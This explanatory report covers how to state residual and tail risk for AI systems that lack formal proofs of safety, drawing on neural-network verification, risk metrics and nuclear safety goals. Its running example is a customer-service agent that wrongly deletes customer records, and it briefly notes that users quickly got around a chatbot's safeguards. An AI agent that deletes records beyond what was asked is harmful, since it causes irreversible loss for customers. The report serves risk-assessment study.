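# Stating residual uncertainty and tolerable tail risk for AI systems without formal guarantees

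## Why AI systems are released without proof of safety

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a system's makers have applied all their safety measures. For decades, engineers who build aircraft and nuclear power plants have estimated how often a serious failure will occur and compared the estimate with a published limit. Developers of artificial intelligence mostly release their systems without stating either number. This is partly because nobody knows how to prove that a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to write text and, increasingly, to operate other software) will never fail badly. Anyone who releases such a model, or licenses its release, therefore accepts some chance of serious failure and has to judge how large that chance is and how much of it to tolerate.

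### What a formal guarantee covers

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification for every input in a stated range. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) contrasts this with a test, which checks only the input tried. The proving software, called a verifier, usually searches for a counterexample, meaning an input in the range that breaks the specification. If the verifier can show that none exists, the system meets the specification.

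The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It took its advice from a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Certified aircraft hardware has little memory, so engineers worried about the table's size and explored replacing it with 45 small neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five inputs (the distance and angle to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft). It scores five possible pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) considers this insufficient because the inputs vary continuously and a fault can lie between two tested points.

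Reluplex, a program that Katz and colleagues wrote, exploits the simplicity of the neurons. Each one either passes a positive value on unchanged or replaces a negative value with zero. Once it is settled which of these each neuron does, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to solve. But the number of combinations doubles with every neuron, so 300 neurons allow up to 2<sup>300</sup> cases. Reluplex therefore puts off the choice for each neuron as long as it can. Often it had to consider both cases separately for only about a tenth of the neurons.

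With it they proved, for instance, that 42 of the networks never answer "clear of conflict" in a defined set of encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. Checking another property took more than four days of computing and still ran out of time on four networks. For a third property they found an input where one network departed from the lookup table, and they planned to retrain that network. Verification has improved greatly since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs settled all 186 standard ACAS Xu queries with a limit of about two minutes per query. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

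These proofs establish only that the advice meets certain written conditions. Katz and colleagues left for future work whether an aircraft that follows the advice avoids a collision. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed the networks and the moving aircraft as one system and found it unsafe. A written condition can also be wrong. In the 2017 work, 35 networks broke a rule that "clear of conflict" should never score worst when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Closer study found this behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice.

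Verifiers are software and have faults of their own. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, so its answers were not fully guaranteed to be correct. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers scored as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample.

### An agent that can delete customers' records

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a language model that can act through software tools, for customer service. The agent handles ten million tasks a month. It answers questions, corrects addresses, issues refunds and closes accounts. One of its tools deletes customers' records, and the serious failure is irreversibly deleting records it should have kept. It would be good to have a formal proof for this agent like those Katz and colleagues obtained for ACAS Xu, but there are several obstacles.

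The best-known obstacle to proof is the amount of computation it requires. Katz and colleagues showed that exact checking is NP-complete, which in practice means that the running time of every known exact method can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Most current verifiers avoid part of the search by calculating, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain the true value. These ranges are quick to compute but can be wider than necessary. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example with two inputs, each between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and their difference, and the next adds those two results, which gives exactly twice the first input, so the true range is −2 to 2. A method that doesn't account for the inputs shared by the sum and the difference returns −4 to 4. Over many layers the excess width compounds until the range is too wide to prove anything, and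 the verifier has to go back to splitting the problem into cases. Memory is also a limit. The weights of a single layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs take about 4 gigabytes, and the verifier needs more for its own bookkeeping.

Size alone is less of a barrier than it used to be. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) puts the limit for exact methods at a few thousand neurons, but the winning program in the 2026 competition settled all 18 queries about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Those queries covered only changes to the pixels of particular images, which is much narrower than the classifier's general behaviour. Transformers, the type of network used in language models, remain harder. The same program settled 123 of 200 queries about two image transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Another tool reported proofs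 for all 200, but that result deserves some caution because the organisers penalised the tool for ten answers elsewhere, and the benchmark's designers had removed most of the cases that would expose a false proof.

For the customer-service agent, the range of inputs is probably a worse problem than the size of the model. A specification for ACAS Xu can describe its inputs with five intervals, but nobody has a comparable description of everything a customer might type. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, and that a verifier with access only to the model's answers may have to try every text, which is infeasible even for fairly short ones.

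One benchmark in the 2026 competition deals with language. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network then classifies the list, for example to recognise that a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The designers generated rewordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box around the resulting numbers. Verifiers then had to check whether the network classifies every point in the box correctly. The two leading programs settled all 1,080 queries, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. Each proof covers only a box around the rewordings the designers generated, and a user's wording may fall outside it. The proofs also don't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

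BEAVER is probably the closest thing to formal verification of a full-size language model. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) applied it to models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment, so each complete response to a prompt also has a probability. BEAVER explores the most probable responses first and runs a fixed checker on each complete one. The total probability of the responses that pass is a lower bound on the chance of a good response, and one minus the total probability of those that fail is an upper bound. Both bounds are certain at every step and tighten as the search continues, but they apply to only one prompt at a time. To cover a whole population of prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues sample from it, which gives a statistical certificate instead of a proof.

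These guarantees also hold only relative to the checker, and more computing power would not remove that limit. Properties such as harmfulness, Wadhwa and colleagues write, "have no complete formal specification". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world outside the conversation. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. People also disagree in some edge cases about whether anyone suffered harm.

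Deleting a record is easier to specify in part. An engineer can require a confirmation code before any deletion runs. But the failure that matters is a wrongful deletion, and a customer who writes "wipe all that and let's start again" may mean the account or just the last three messages. A specification that determined what every such message meant would have to contain most of what a good human clerk knows.

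Evidence of safety can also become outdated when the system or its environment changes. A proof about a network holds for one set of weights, so each retraining requires a new proof, and any assumptions about the environment can fail even if the weights stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that has driven a million miles safely. If other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, that record no longer reflects the risk. The researchers advise developers to assume that conditions will change, partly because powerful AI itself creates new situations. The company in the example may reorganise its database, its customers may learn which phrases get quick results, and some people will deliberately look for weaknesses. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

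Proof is still useful for parts of such a system. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends formal verification for the software around an agent, such as the access controls that decide which records it can read or change, though it grants that this cannot eliminate all risks. Formal verification is also becoming less laborious. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the leading models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof, and nobody needs to trust their proofs because a proof checker rejects invalid ones. Over two months, an AI coding tool did most of the work on the program that came second in the 2026 competition. So the company might well be able to prove that its agent can never access the records of anyone except the customer in the conversation. That would rule out some of the worst accidents, but it would not show whether the agent has understood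 the customer correctly.

Dalrymple and colleagues still aim for quantitative guarantees for advanced AI. These would require a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of acceptable effects written in terms of that model, and a verifier that can prove the system meets the specification or bound the probability that it doesn't. The researchers accept that the model may be wrong, but argue that every safety case relies on assumptions about the world and that a model at least makes them explicit.

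### The vocabulary of remaining risk

Without a proof of safety, the company has to reason about risk, which combines how likely a failure is with how bad it would be. A household worries more about a fire than about spilled coffee, even though a fire is much less likely, because a fire can destroy the whole house. The agent's mistakes also vary in severity. Losing an account history is much worse than giving a wrong opening time, so an error rate that counts them equally is a poor measure of risk.

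van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, illustrate residual risk with a playground. Its builders can keep the climbing frames low, put soft ground under them, round off the edges and ask parents to stay close. Children will still fall now and then. For the agent, residual risk is the chance of wrongful deletion that persists with the confirmation codes, access controls and monitoring all in place, together with the damage it would do.

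Tail risk is the risk from outcomes that are rare but very harmful. A house by a river may have a damp cellar most winters, but once in several generations a flood may carry the house away. The owner would learn almost nothing about that flood from an average year. If an AI agent loses one customer's record, the harm is serious for that customer, but misreading an instruction and deleting thousands of customers' records would be much further out in the tail.

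Tolerable risk is a level of risk that people accept in return for a benefit and keep under review. Most adults travel by car despite knowing that cars kill people, because they need to get to work, and governments keep revising speed limits and seat-belt rules. A tolerable risk is not necessarily negligible, and it can stop being tolerable when the benefit shrinks or somebody finds a cheap way to reduce the risk.

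Uncertainty about a risk comes in two kinds. Chance variation cannot be removed by more study, just as nobody can predict the next roll of a die they know to be fair. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more evidence could reduce it. A die that may be loaded involves both. Someone could learn a good deal about the loading from a few hundred rolls, but still could not predict the next roll with certainty. The company also faces both kinds. Even if it knew its agent's true rate of wrongful deletion, the number of lost records would vary from month to month. It does not know that rate, and with a new agent this ignorance may well be the larger problem.

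### Release without a stated level

If some risk always remains, then releasing a system implies that somebody has accepted that risk, even if nobody wrote down how much risk was acceptable. The company could have delayed the agent, removed its deletion tool, or required a human to approve each deletion. By launching the agent as it is, the company treats the remaining chance of lost records as low enough.

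A developer that releases an AI system without estimating its risk is deciding to accept whatever the level of risk turns out to be. This is arguably a broader decision than accepting a known level, because it sets no limit. The developer might object that it cannot have accepted a level it never knew. An unexamined risk does reflect differently on the people in charge than a considered one, but customers bear the same risk in both cases.

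Leaving the acceptable risk unstated makes the decision to release a system hard to examine. van Lier and colleagues hold that residual risk is acceptable only when it is limited and justified and when its assessment remains open to change. It is hard for outsiders to check a limit that nobody has stated, or for anyone to revise an assessment that is only a general feeling of confidence. Levy and Perl, who propose sampling-based certificates for AI systems, want an authority to set the acceptable failure probability as a value judgement, and engineers then to check whether a system meets it. If neither step is written down, the people who run the tests also make the value judgement, perhaps without noticing. The law does not yet fill this gap. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to pass an assessment before they reach the market, but Levy and Perl found no major framework that sets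 a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

If the company launches its agent after a good run of tests and publishes nothing further, it has accepted some rate of wrongful deletion on its customers' behalf. The customers cannot tell whether that rate is one record a year or one a day, and quite possibly the company cannot either.

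## What a statement of remaining risk should report

A company that tells customers how often its AI agent wrongly deletes records has to say what counts as a wrongful deletion, how much use the figure covers and how sure it is of the figure. Much of the vocabulary for such statements comes from arguments about nuclear power around 1980.

### Kaplan and Garrick's definition

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) treats risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. An analyst answers them with a list of triplets (s, p, x), each giving a scenario, its probability and the damage it would do, and the risk is the whole list.

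Critics of nuclear risk studies had objected that no list of accident scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick reply that the analyst should add a line called "other" for everything nobody has thought of, and estimate its probability as for any other line. The analyst always knows at least that no such accident has happened yet, because it would otherwise be on the list. This evidence is stronger the longer the system has been observed. An AI agent released last month has almost no record, so its "other" line should be given a substantial probability.

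Kaplan and Garrick also separate frequency from probability. A frequency is how often something happens over repeated trials, which may be imaginary. A probability is a degree of confidence, which they calibrate using a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence someone has, before drawing a coupon blindfolded, that its number will be 632 or less. They give a single number for the chance of heads on the next toss of a coin, but for the share of heads in 10,000 tosses they give a curve over the possible shares, because they don't know the share in advance. Averaging over the curve gives the chance for the next toss, but you can't recover the curve from that chance alone.

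For the agent, the frequency is the unknown share of tasks that end in a wrongful deletion, and the probability curve describes the company's beliefs about that share. Kaplan and Garrick hold that two rational people with the same evidence must draw the same curve. This seems optimistic for a new kind of system, where there is little evidence and people start from different assumptions.

A usable statement needs these elements and a few more, because somebody has to make a decision with it. For the agent it might look like this, with figures invented for illustration:

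| Part | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| Harmful event | Permanent deletion of one or more records that the customer did not ask to delete, counted once per mistake |
| Exposure | Ten million tasks a month |
| Operating conditions | Version 4 of the agent; typed requests in English; confirmation codes and access controls switched on |
| Estimated rate | 1 event in 10 million tasks |
| Uncertainty | 90% confident that the rate is below 1 in 4 million |
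| Severity | Usually one record; 20,000 records about once in ten years |
| Limit | On average, at most three events a month, and at most one event of 10,000 records or more in five years |
| Assumptions | Customers phrase requests much as they did last year; the logs capture every deletion |
| Who accepts the risk | The head of customer operations, by name |
| When the statement lapses | On any new model version, tool or language; after five events in one month; otherwise after six months |

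### The event, the exposure and the conditions

The statement should define the events it covers precisely enough that two people reading the same logs would count the same number. "Unsafe behaviour" is too vague for this. "Wrongful deletion" is better, but it doesn't specify whether a record restored from a backup counts, or whether one mistake that removes 5,000 records is one event or 5,000. Either answer to each question can work if the company states it. The categories of scenario also shouldn't overlap, as Kaplan and Garrick note, or the analyst may count one accident twice.

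Exposure is the amount of use over which the company counts the risk. A chance of 1 in 10 million per task sounds negligible, but the agent handles ten million tasks a month. If each task has a probability p of a wrongful deletion, then it passes without one with probability 1 − p. If the tasks are independent, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The chance of at least one wrongful deletion is therefore

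1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If p is 1 in 10 million and n is 10 million tasks a month, the chance of at least one event in a month is about 63%. The average is one event a month, but about 37% of months would have none, another 37% would have one, and the rest would have two or more. Over a year, the chance of at least one event exceeds 99.999%. To reduce the monthly chance to 1%, the company would need a rate of about 1 event per billion tasks.

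The formula is exact only if failures are independent and every task has the same chance of failure. Real failures often share a cause. If an update makes the agent misread a common phrase, the resulting deletions will cluster. For the same average rate, clustering makes a month with any deletions less likely than the formula predicts, but makes the bad months worse. A company that expects shared causes should report how many deletions a bad month could involve, as well as the chance of having one.

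The choice of denominator can also change how serious a risk seems. Suppose one task in a thousand involves a request to delete something. One wrongful deletion in 10 million tasks is then one in 10,000 deletion requests. The second rate is a thousand times higher, though the risk is the same, and it is probably more useful. If news of a data breach led ten times as many customers to ask for deletions, the rate per task would rise about tenfold even though the agent had not changed, while the rate per deletion request would stay about the same.

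That example also shows why the statement needs operating conditions, meaning the users, tasks, tools and safeguards for which it should hold. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample claim that a system is safe when authorised employees use it with text-only inputs from internal data. A company can enforce conditions like these. The customer-service agent has to deal with whoever writes in, so its enforceable conditions are mostly technical: which version is running, which tools it can reach, and whether the confirmation codes are on. The company can't enforce how customers behave, so its expectations about their behaviour belong with the assumptions.

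### How sure the company is of the rate

Very different states of knowledge can produce the same best estimate. Suppose long experience has shown that the agent's rate is very close to 1 in 10 million. The chance of at least one wrongful deletion next month is then 63%, as above. Suppose instead that the engineers think there is a 1 in 10 chance that the latest version has a fault. If it does, the agent will wrongly delete a record in one of every million tasks; otherwise it will almost never do so. The average rate is again 1 in 10 million, but the chance of a wrongful deletion next month is only about 10%, and if any happen, there will probably be around ten.

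The company should respond differently in the two cases. If it suspects a fault, one quiet month would all but rule the fault out, so it makes sense to release the agent slowly and watch. If the rate is well established at 1 in 10 million, more than a third of months would be quiet anyway, and the company would learn almost nothing from one more. The figure "1 in 10 million" alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so the statement should report the uncertainty separately.

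Kaplan and Garrick would have the company report percentiles of its belief about the failure rate, for example that it is 90% confident the rate is below 1 in 4 million. At that rate, the agent would average 2.5 events a month, with a 92% chance of at least one. An upper confidence bound is calculated from test data without any prior belief about this agent. At 95% confidence, the method gives a bound below the true failure rate in at most 5% of repeated uses. Readers will confuse the two unless the company says which one it is reporting.

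### How bad the harm could be

TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives a common shortcut for combining likelihood and severity: multiply the probability of an event by its consequences. The result is an expected loss, in units such as euros per year. Kaplan and Garrick find this misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. The trouble is easy to see if the agent's twelve expected events a year vary in size:

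| What happens | Expected events a year | Records lost in each | Events a year at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads a request and deletes one record | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| It deletes everything linked to a business account | 0.9 | 50 | 1 |
| It applies one customer's request to a whole list | 0.1 | 20,000 | 0.1 |

The expected loss is 11 + 45 + 2,000, or 2,056 records a year. About 97% of it comes from an event that the company should expect once a decade. Anyone who counted incidents would correctly conclude that the typical failure loses one record, but might overlook nearly all of the expected harm. The figure of 2,056 is not much help either, because hardly any year would come close to it. The company would lose a few dozen records in most years and 20,000 in an occasional year.

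The last column of the table contains the points of an exceedance curve, a graph of how often to expect harm of at least each size. If scenario i has frequency f<sub>i</sub> and damage x<sub>i</sub>, the height of the curve at x is

F(x) = the sum of f<sub>i</sub> over all scenarios with x<sub>i</sub> ≥ x

Kaplan and Garrick call this the risk curve. With two kinds of harm, the curve becomes a surface. They reproduce a table for a 1,000-mile train shipment of spent nuclear fuel, with the number of people exposed on one axis and the dose on the other. The chance that at least one person would receive at least the smallest listed dose was about 1 in 85,000. The chance that at least a thousand people would each receive a million times that dose was about 1 in 230 million. Because the frequencies are uncertain, Kaplan and Garrick want a family of curves, one for each level of confidence. The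 company could draw one curve for its best estimates and another that it is 90% confident lies above the true curve.

Many organisations still want a single number. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) argues that expected performance is a weak guide in high-stakes settings because unlikely conditions can account for most of the harm to society. Financial firms commonly use two other measures, both based on the total loss L over a stated period such as a year.

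The quantile at level α, which banks call value at risk, is the smallest amount x for which the chance of losing no more than x is at least α:

VaR<sub>α</sub> = min { x : P(L ≤ x) ≥ α }

At α = 99%, losses exceed it in at most one year in a hundred. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 1 − α of cases, which is the average of all the quantiles above α:

ES<sub>α</sub> = 1/(1 − α) × ∫<sub>α</sub><sup>1</sup> VaR<sub>u</sub> du

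Take a firm that is certain to lose $1 million every year, and another with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $1 billion. Their expected losses are equal. For the second firm, the chance of losing nothing is 99.9%, so its 99% quantile is zero. The worst 1% of its years contain the billion-dollar loss a tenth of the time and no loss otherwise, so the 99% expected shortfall is $100 million. A third firm, with a 1 in 100 chance of losing $100 million, makes the comparison more interesting:

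| Measure, per year | $1 million for certain | 1 in 100 chance of $100 million | 1 in 1,000 chance of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 99% quantile | $1 million | 0 | 0 |
| 99% expected shortfall | $1 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 99.9% expected shortfall | $1 million | $100 million | $1 billion |

The expected loss doesn't distinguish between these firms, even though one can budget for its loss and another may go bankrupt. The quantile is arguably worse, because it ranks the firm that could lose a billion dollars as safer than the firm that loses a steady million. It doesn't measure the size of losses beyond its level, so a company required to keep its 99% quantile at zero could still risk losing a billion dollars, as long as its total chance of any loss stayed below 1%.

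Expected shortfall does reflect the rare loss, but at the 99% level it is the same for a 1 in 100 chance of losing $100 million and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 billion. When every loss falls within the worst 1% of years, the 99% expected shortfall is a hundred times the expected loss, so it ranks the firms the same way. A stricter level separates these two cases, but the same problem recurs with rarer and larger losses. Expected shortfall also depends most on the outcomes for which a company has the least data. It is probably the best of the three measures if there is room for only one number, but the curve is better.

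### Words in place of numbers

Many risk statements contain no numbers. Developers of the most advanced models can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, they are expected to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can choose the format. They may give ranges of percentages and of damage in euros, but they may also write "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", or rate a risk "moderate". AI companies' own reports mostly use verbal ratings like these.

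The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has tried harder than most bodies to make likelihood terms precise by using a fixed scale. "Virtually certain" means a probability of 99% to 100%, "likely" means 66% to 100%, "about as likely as not" means 33% to 66%, and the lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", means 0% to 1%. Which Fish, an Australian seafood site that borrows the scale, notes that the boundaries are fuzzy.

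This suits climate projections, but it is much too coarse for a system that acts millions of times. A failure in every 200 tasks and a failure in every 10 million would both be "exceptionally unlikely" per task. The correct term also depends on the exposure. At a rate of 1 in 10 million tasks, a wrongful deletion by the agent is exceptionally unlikely on any given task, about as likely as not in a given month, and virtually certain within a year. A company could correctly use whichever description it preferred, so a likelihood term needs a stated exposure as much as a number does.

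The IPCC has a separate scale for confidence, which is based on the amount of evidence and how far experts agree, according to *Uncertainty* (2022), a book chapter on how the panel works. An author can therefore call an outcome unlikely and add that the evidence for saying so is poor, much as Kaplan and Garrick separate a frequency from uncertainty about it. But *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three of the panel's special reports, recounts criticism that authors applied the framework inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear. A company that invents its own ratings is unlikely to do better than authors who had official guidance.

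Readers are a further source of error. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* notes that when researchers ask people to translate words like these into numbers, the answers vary widely. It criticises an IPCC summary for policymakers for using such terms without printing the numbers beside them, and argues that "medium confidence" at the end of a general statement conveys little more than "we think that".

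A range of probabilities expresses uncertainty better than an adjective does. People usually defend words by saying that a number would suggest more knowledge than anyone has, which is a fair worry about a single figure like 0.0000001. But a range such as "between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a million" shows how little is known, and a reader can still multiply it by the number of tasks. Kaplan and Garrick go further and write that when data are insufficient, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability." Words do help people who won't work through the figures, so a sensible compromise is to print the word with its number and exposure next to it.

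### A limit that means something

An estimate supports a decision only if it can be compared with a limit that measures the same thing. Lee and colleagues give an example of how a developer might reason statistically. An organisation has set a risk threshold of 0.25 for a new process-analysis system. Testing and field data gave the system a "risk score" of 0.18, which is below the threshold, so the organisation considers the system acceptable for deployment.

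Nobody outside the organisation could check this decision. The example doesn't name a harmful event, so 0.18 could be a probability, a share of failed tests or a total of points on some form. It doesn't give an exposure either. A 0.18 chance of at least one wrongful deletion in a month of the agent's work would mean a rate of about 1 in 50 million tasks, while a 0.18 chance per task would mean 1.8 million wrongful deletions a month. The score also has no range, and if plausible values ran from 0.10 to 0.30, the system might well be over the limit. The example gives no reason for setting that limit at 0.25 rather than 0.15, at which the same system would have failed.

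Lee and colleagues offer the example only to illustrate a form of reasoning, and they too object to vague limits. They reviewed 112 studies of safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and found that acceptance criteria were a recurring weakness. Many studies claimed that a system was no worse than some baseline without establishing how safe the baseline was or setting a numerical threshold. Lee and colleagues' own pattern for threshold decisions requires the deployment context, a treatment of uncertainty and a justification of the threshold.

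In their more concrete case study, an AI model replaced one of the two people who score government tenders, and the researchers compared this pair with two humans on 200 synthetic cases. The reviewers' inconsistency was 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% with two humans, against a limit of 5%. Even here, the paper gives the difference between the two arrangements as −0.2% in one place and 2.8% in another, though 2.8% is the level of inconsistency with the AI. Both figures are below 5%, so the conclusion holds, but with a limit of 1% the system would pass if judged by −0.2% and fail if judged by 2.8%.

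Whether a system passes can also depend on which part of the estimate the company compares with the limit. In the agent's table, the limit is three events a month and the best estimate is one. The company is 90% confident that the figure is below 2.5, so the agent passes even on the pessimistic figure. The gap between the estimate and the limit is a safety margin, kept because the estimate may be wrong. The European Commission's code requires a safety margin for the models it covers. Developers have to allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past, and for safeguards that people may get around.

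Where harms vary a lot in size, one limit is rarely enough. Kaplan and Garrick describe two designs whose risk curves cross, one with more small accidents and the other with more large ones, and observe that neither is riskier overall. An analyst can still rank them by weighting each size of loss and adding up the results, but this discards most of the information in the curves. The agent's limit therefore has two parts, one for all events and one for events of 10,000 records or more. For accidents with many deaths, regulators in some other fields draw a line that sets such a limit at each death toll.

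Kaplan and Garrick have a deeper objection to fixed limits. They write, "Considered in isolation, no risk is acceptable!" Their reason is that the choice is always between options with different costs, benefits and risks. On this view, the statement should mention the alternatives the company rejected. The agent receives about 10,000 deletion requests a month. A person who needed one minute to check each would spend about 170 hours a month, roughly one full-time job. Holding deleted records for 30 days before erasing them might cost even less. If either measure would prevent most of the harm, the company could hardly call the present risk tolerable merely because it is under three events a month. A limit is still useful as a ceiling, since a customer can check it without knowing the company's costs.

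### Assumptions, ownership and expiry

Any estimate of risk depends on what the person making it knows, so readers need to see the evidence and assumptions behind it. Kaplan and Garrick recall a case in Los Angeles in which someone put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. Before reaching inside, the man would have said there was no risk, because he didn't know about the snake.

Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, lists what an organisation should record about software that no one fully understands. His conditions include a stated scope with explicit assumptions, evidence that people can inspect independently of the system, and a visible list of what remains unknown. For example, a database log would count as evidence that an agent deleted the right record, but the agent's own report would not. The unknowns might include untested languages and logs that were never kept. Dykstra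 wants each unknown tied to a particular claim, an owner and a response. He accepts that the list will be incomplete, but thinks that naming gaps helps an organisation guard more of them and react faster to surprises.

Somebody also has to accept the risk. Dykstra warns that this can become a ritual in which people sign a risk register without knowing what uncertainty they are accepting, or what would change their minds. In one arrangement that counts as sufficient for large developers under the European Commission's code, the executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks from their models, and a different executive, with no responsibility for those activities, monitors how they manage the risks. The code applies to general-purpose models and not to systems built on them, such as the customer-service agent, but the separation makes sense there too. The head of customer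 operations benefits when the agent closes tasks quickly, so someone else should count the deletions. Whoever signs should also have the authority to switch off the deletion tool, because otherwise the signature mainly determines who is blamed afterwards.

The statement should also include the conditions under which it stops applying, because systems and their surroundings change. Developers that follow the European Commission's code must list the foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. They must update their report if one of those conditions occurs, the model gains new abilities or tools, people start using it in materially different ways, or there is a serious incident or near miss. If the developer's own change to the model triggers the update, the developer must finish updating the report before the changed version reaches the market.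 For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

"Materially different" leaves room for argument, so a number is better where possible. If the agent's true rate is 1 in 10 million, five or more wrongful deletions will occur in only about one month in 270. Even at the pessimistic rate of 1 in 4 million, that would happen in about one month in nine. Five deletions in a month would therefore be fairly strong evidence against the best estimate. If that happens, the company should withdraw the statement, and probably the deletion tool, until someone finds out why.

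## How other engineering fields set tolerable risk

A company that limits its agent to three wrongful deletions a month should expect someone to ask why the limit isn't one or thirty. Regulators of power plants, aircraft and factories have faced that question for decades. They use more judgement and rougher arithmetic than their published figures suggest, and most warn against relying on the figures alone.

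### Nuclear power

American law requires nuclear plants to provide "adequate protection" of the public but does not define the phrase. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), early regulators approved plants without directly addressing how safe was safe enough or quantifying the residual risk they were accepting. Nobody had a method for quantifying that risk before the Rasmussen study of 1975. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, two inquiries urged the NRC to explain its safety philosophy. An advisory committee drafted trial goals in 1980, and the NRC adopted its final policy in August 1986 after workshops, public comments and a two-year trial.

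Under the policy, people near a plant should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health", and two objectives put numbers on this. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. Industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 puts the two objectives at 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year.

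The NRC chose the 0.1% figure by judgement, not calculation. It thought the figure low enough that neighbours would have no special concern about the plant, and added that a larger risk would not necessarily be significant. Many in the industry had argued for 1%.

The calculated risk also depends on the area over which it is averaged. In 1982 the NRC proposed to average the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles. Most of the radiation exposure would occur much closer to the plant, so the average would have included many people at little risk and made the same plant look safer. The advisory committee also pointed out that the cancer objective limits individual risk regardless of how many people live nearby. A plant beside a city can meet it as easily as one surrounded by farmland, though an accident near the city could kill far more people.

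Predicting deaths requires a long chain of uncertain calculations, so in practice the NRC mostly uses the frequency of two events that come earlier in an accident. Core damage, a loss of cooling that severely damages the reactor's fuel, should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. A large early release, meaning a major escape of radioactive material before people nearby have evacuated, should happen less than once in 100,000.

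The core damage figure appeared in several early proposals. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, supported it, arguing that an accident as serious as Three Mile Island should happen only once in several decades across all the reactors the group expected. With 100 reactors, the limit allows an average of one core damage accident a century.

The 1986 policy suggested a limit of one "large release" in a million reactor-years but did not define the term. NRC staff spent years trying to define it, and concluded in 1993 that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. The NRC let them stop looking. They later used existing risk studies to estimate how rare an early release had to be to meet the objective for prompt deaths. Their estimate was one in 100,000 reactor-years.

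The NRC compares its objectives with mean estimates of risk, which give weight to unlikely but bad possibilities. It also wants to see the range of uncertainty, and it requires several independent layers of protection in case the estimates are wrong. In 1990 it judged the uncertainties still too large for the numbers to serve as licensing requirements.

The 1983 trial version of the objectives excluded sabotage because there was no basis for measuring the risk. The objectives also leave out land contamination, although NRC staff noted in 1997 that it could be a major effect of accidents like Chernobyl. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the NRC decided only to update its guidance on analysing costs and benefits.

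The 1986 policy has never changed, but US licensing rules have started to give risk figures a larger role. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) notes that such figures had informed decisions for decades without being formally required. Under Part 53, an optional licensing route that took effect on April 29, 2026, applicants must use comprehensive risk metrics that the NRC accepts, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that applicants propose the metrics and targets themselves.

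An earlier draft of Part 53 would have made the health objectives binding. According to comments on that draft published by the NRC, the objectives were removed because the safety goals apply to nuclear plants in general and not to any particular plant. In *Part 53*, the Breakthrough Institute criticizes the final rule for not defining "safe enough" and expects most applicants to use established benchmarks anyway. In August 2026 the NRC issued a draft guide to the metrics and targets its staff would accept, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants*.

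### One in a billion flight hours

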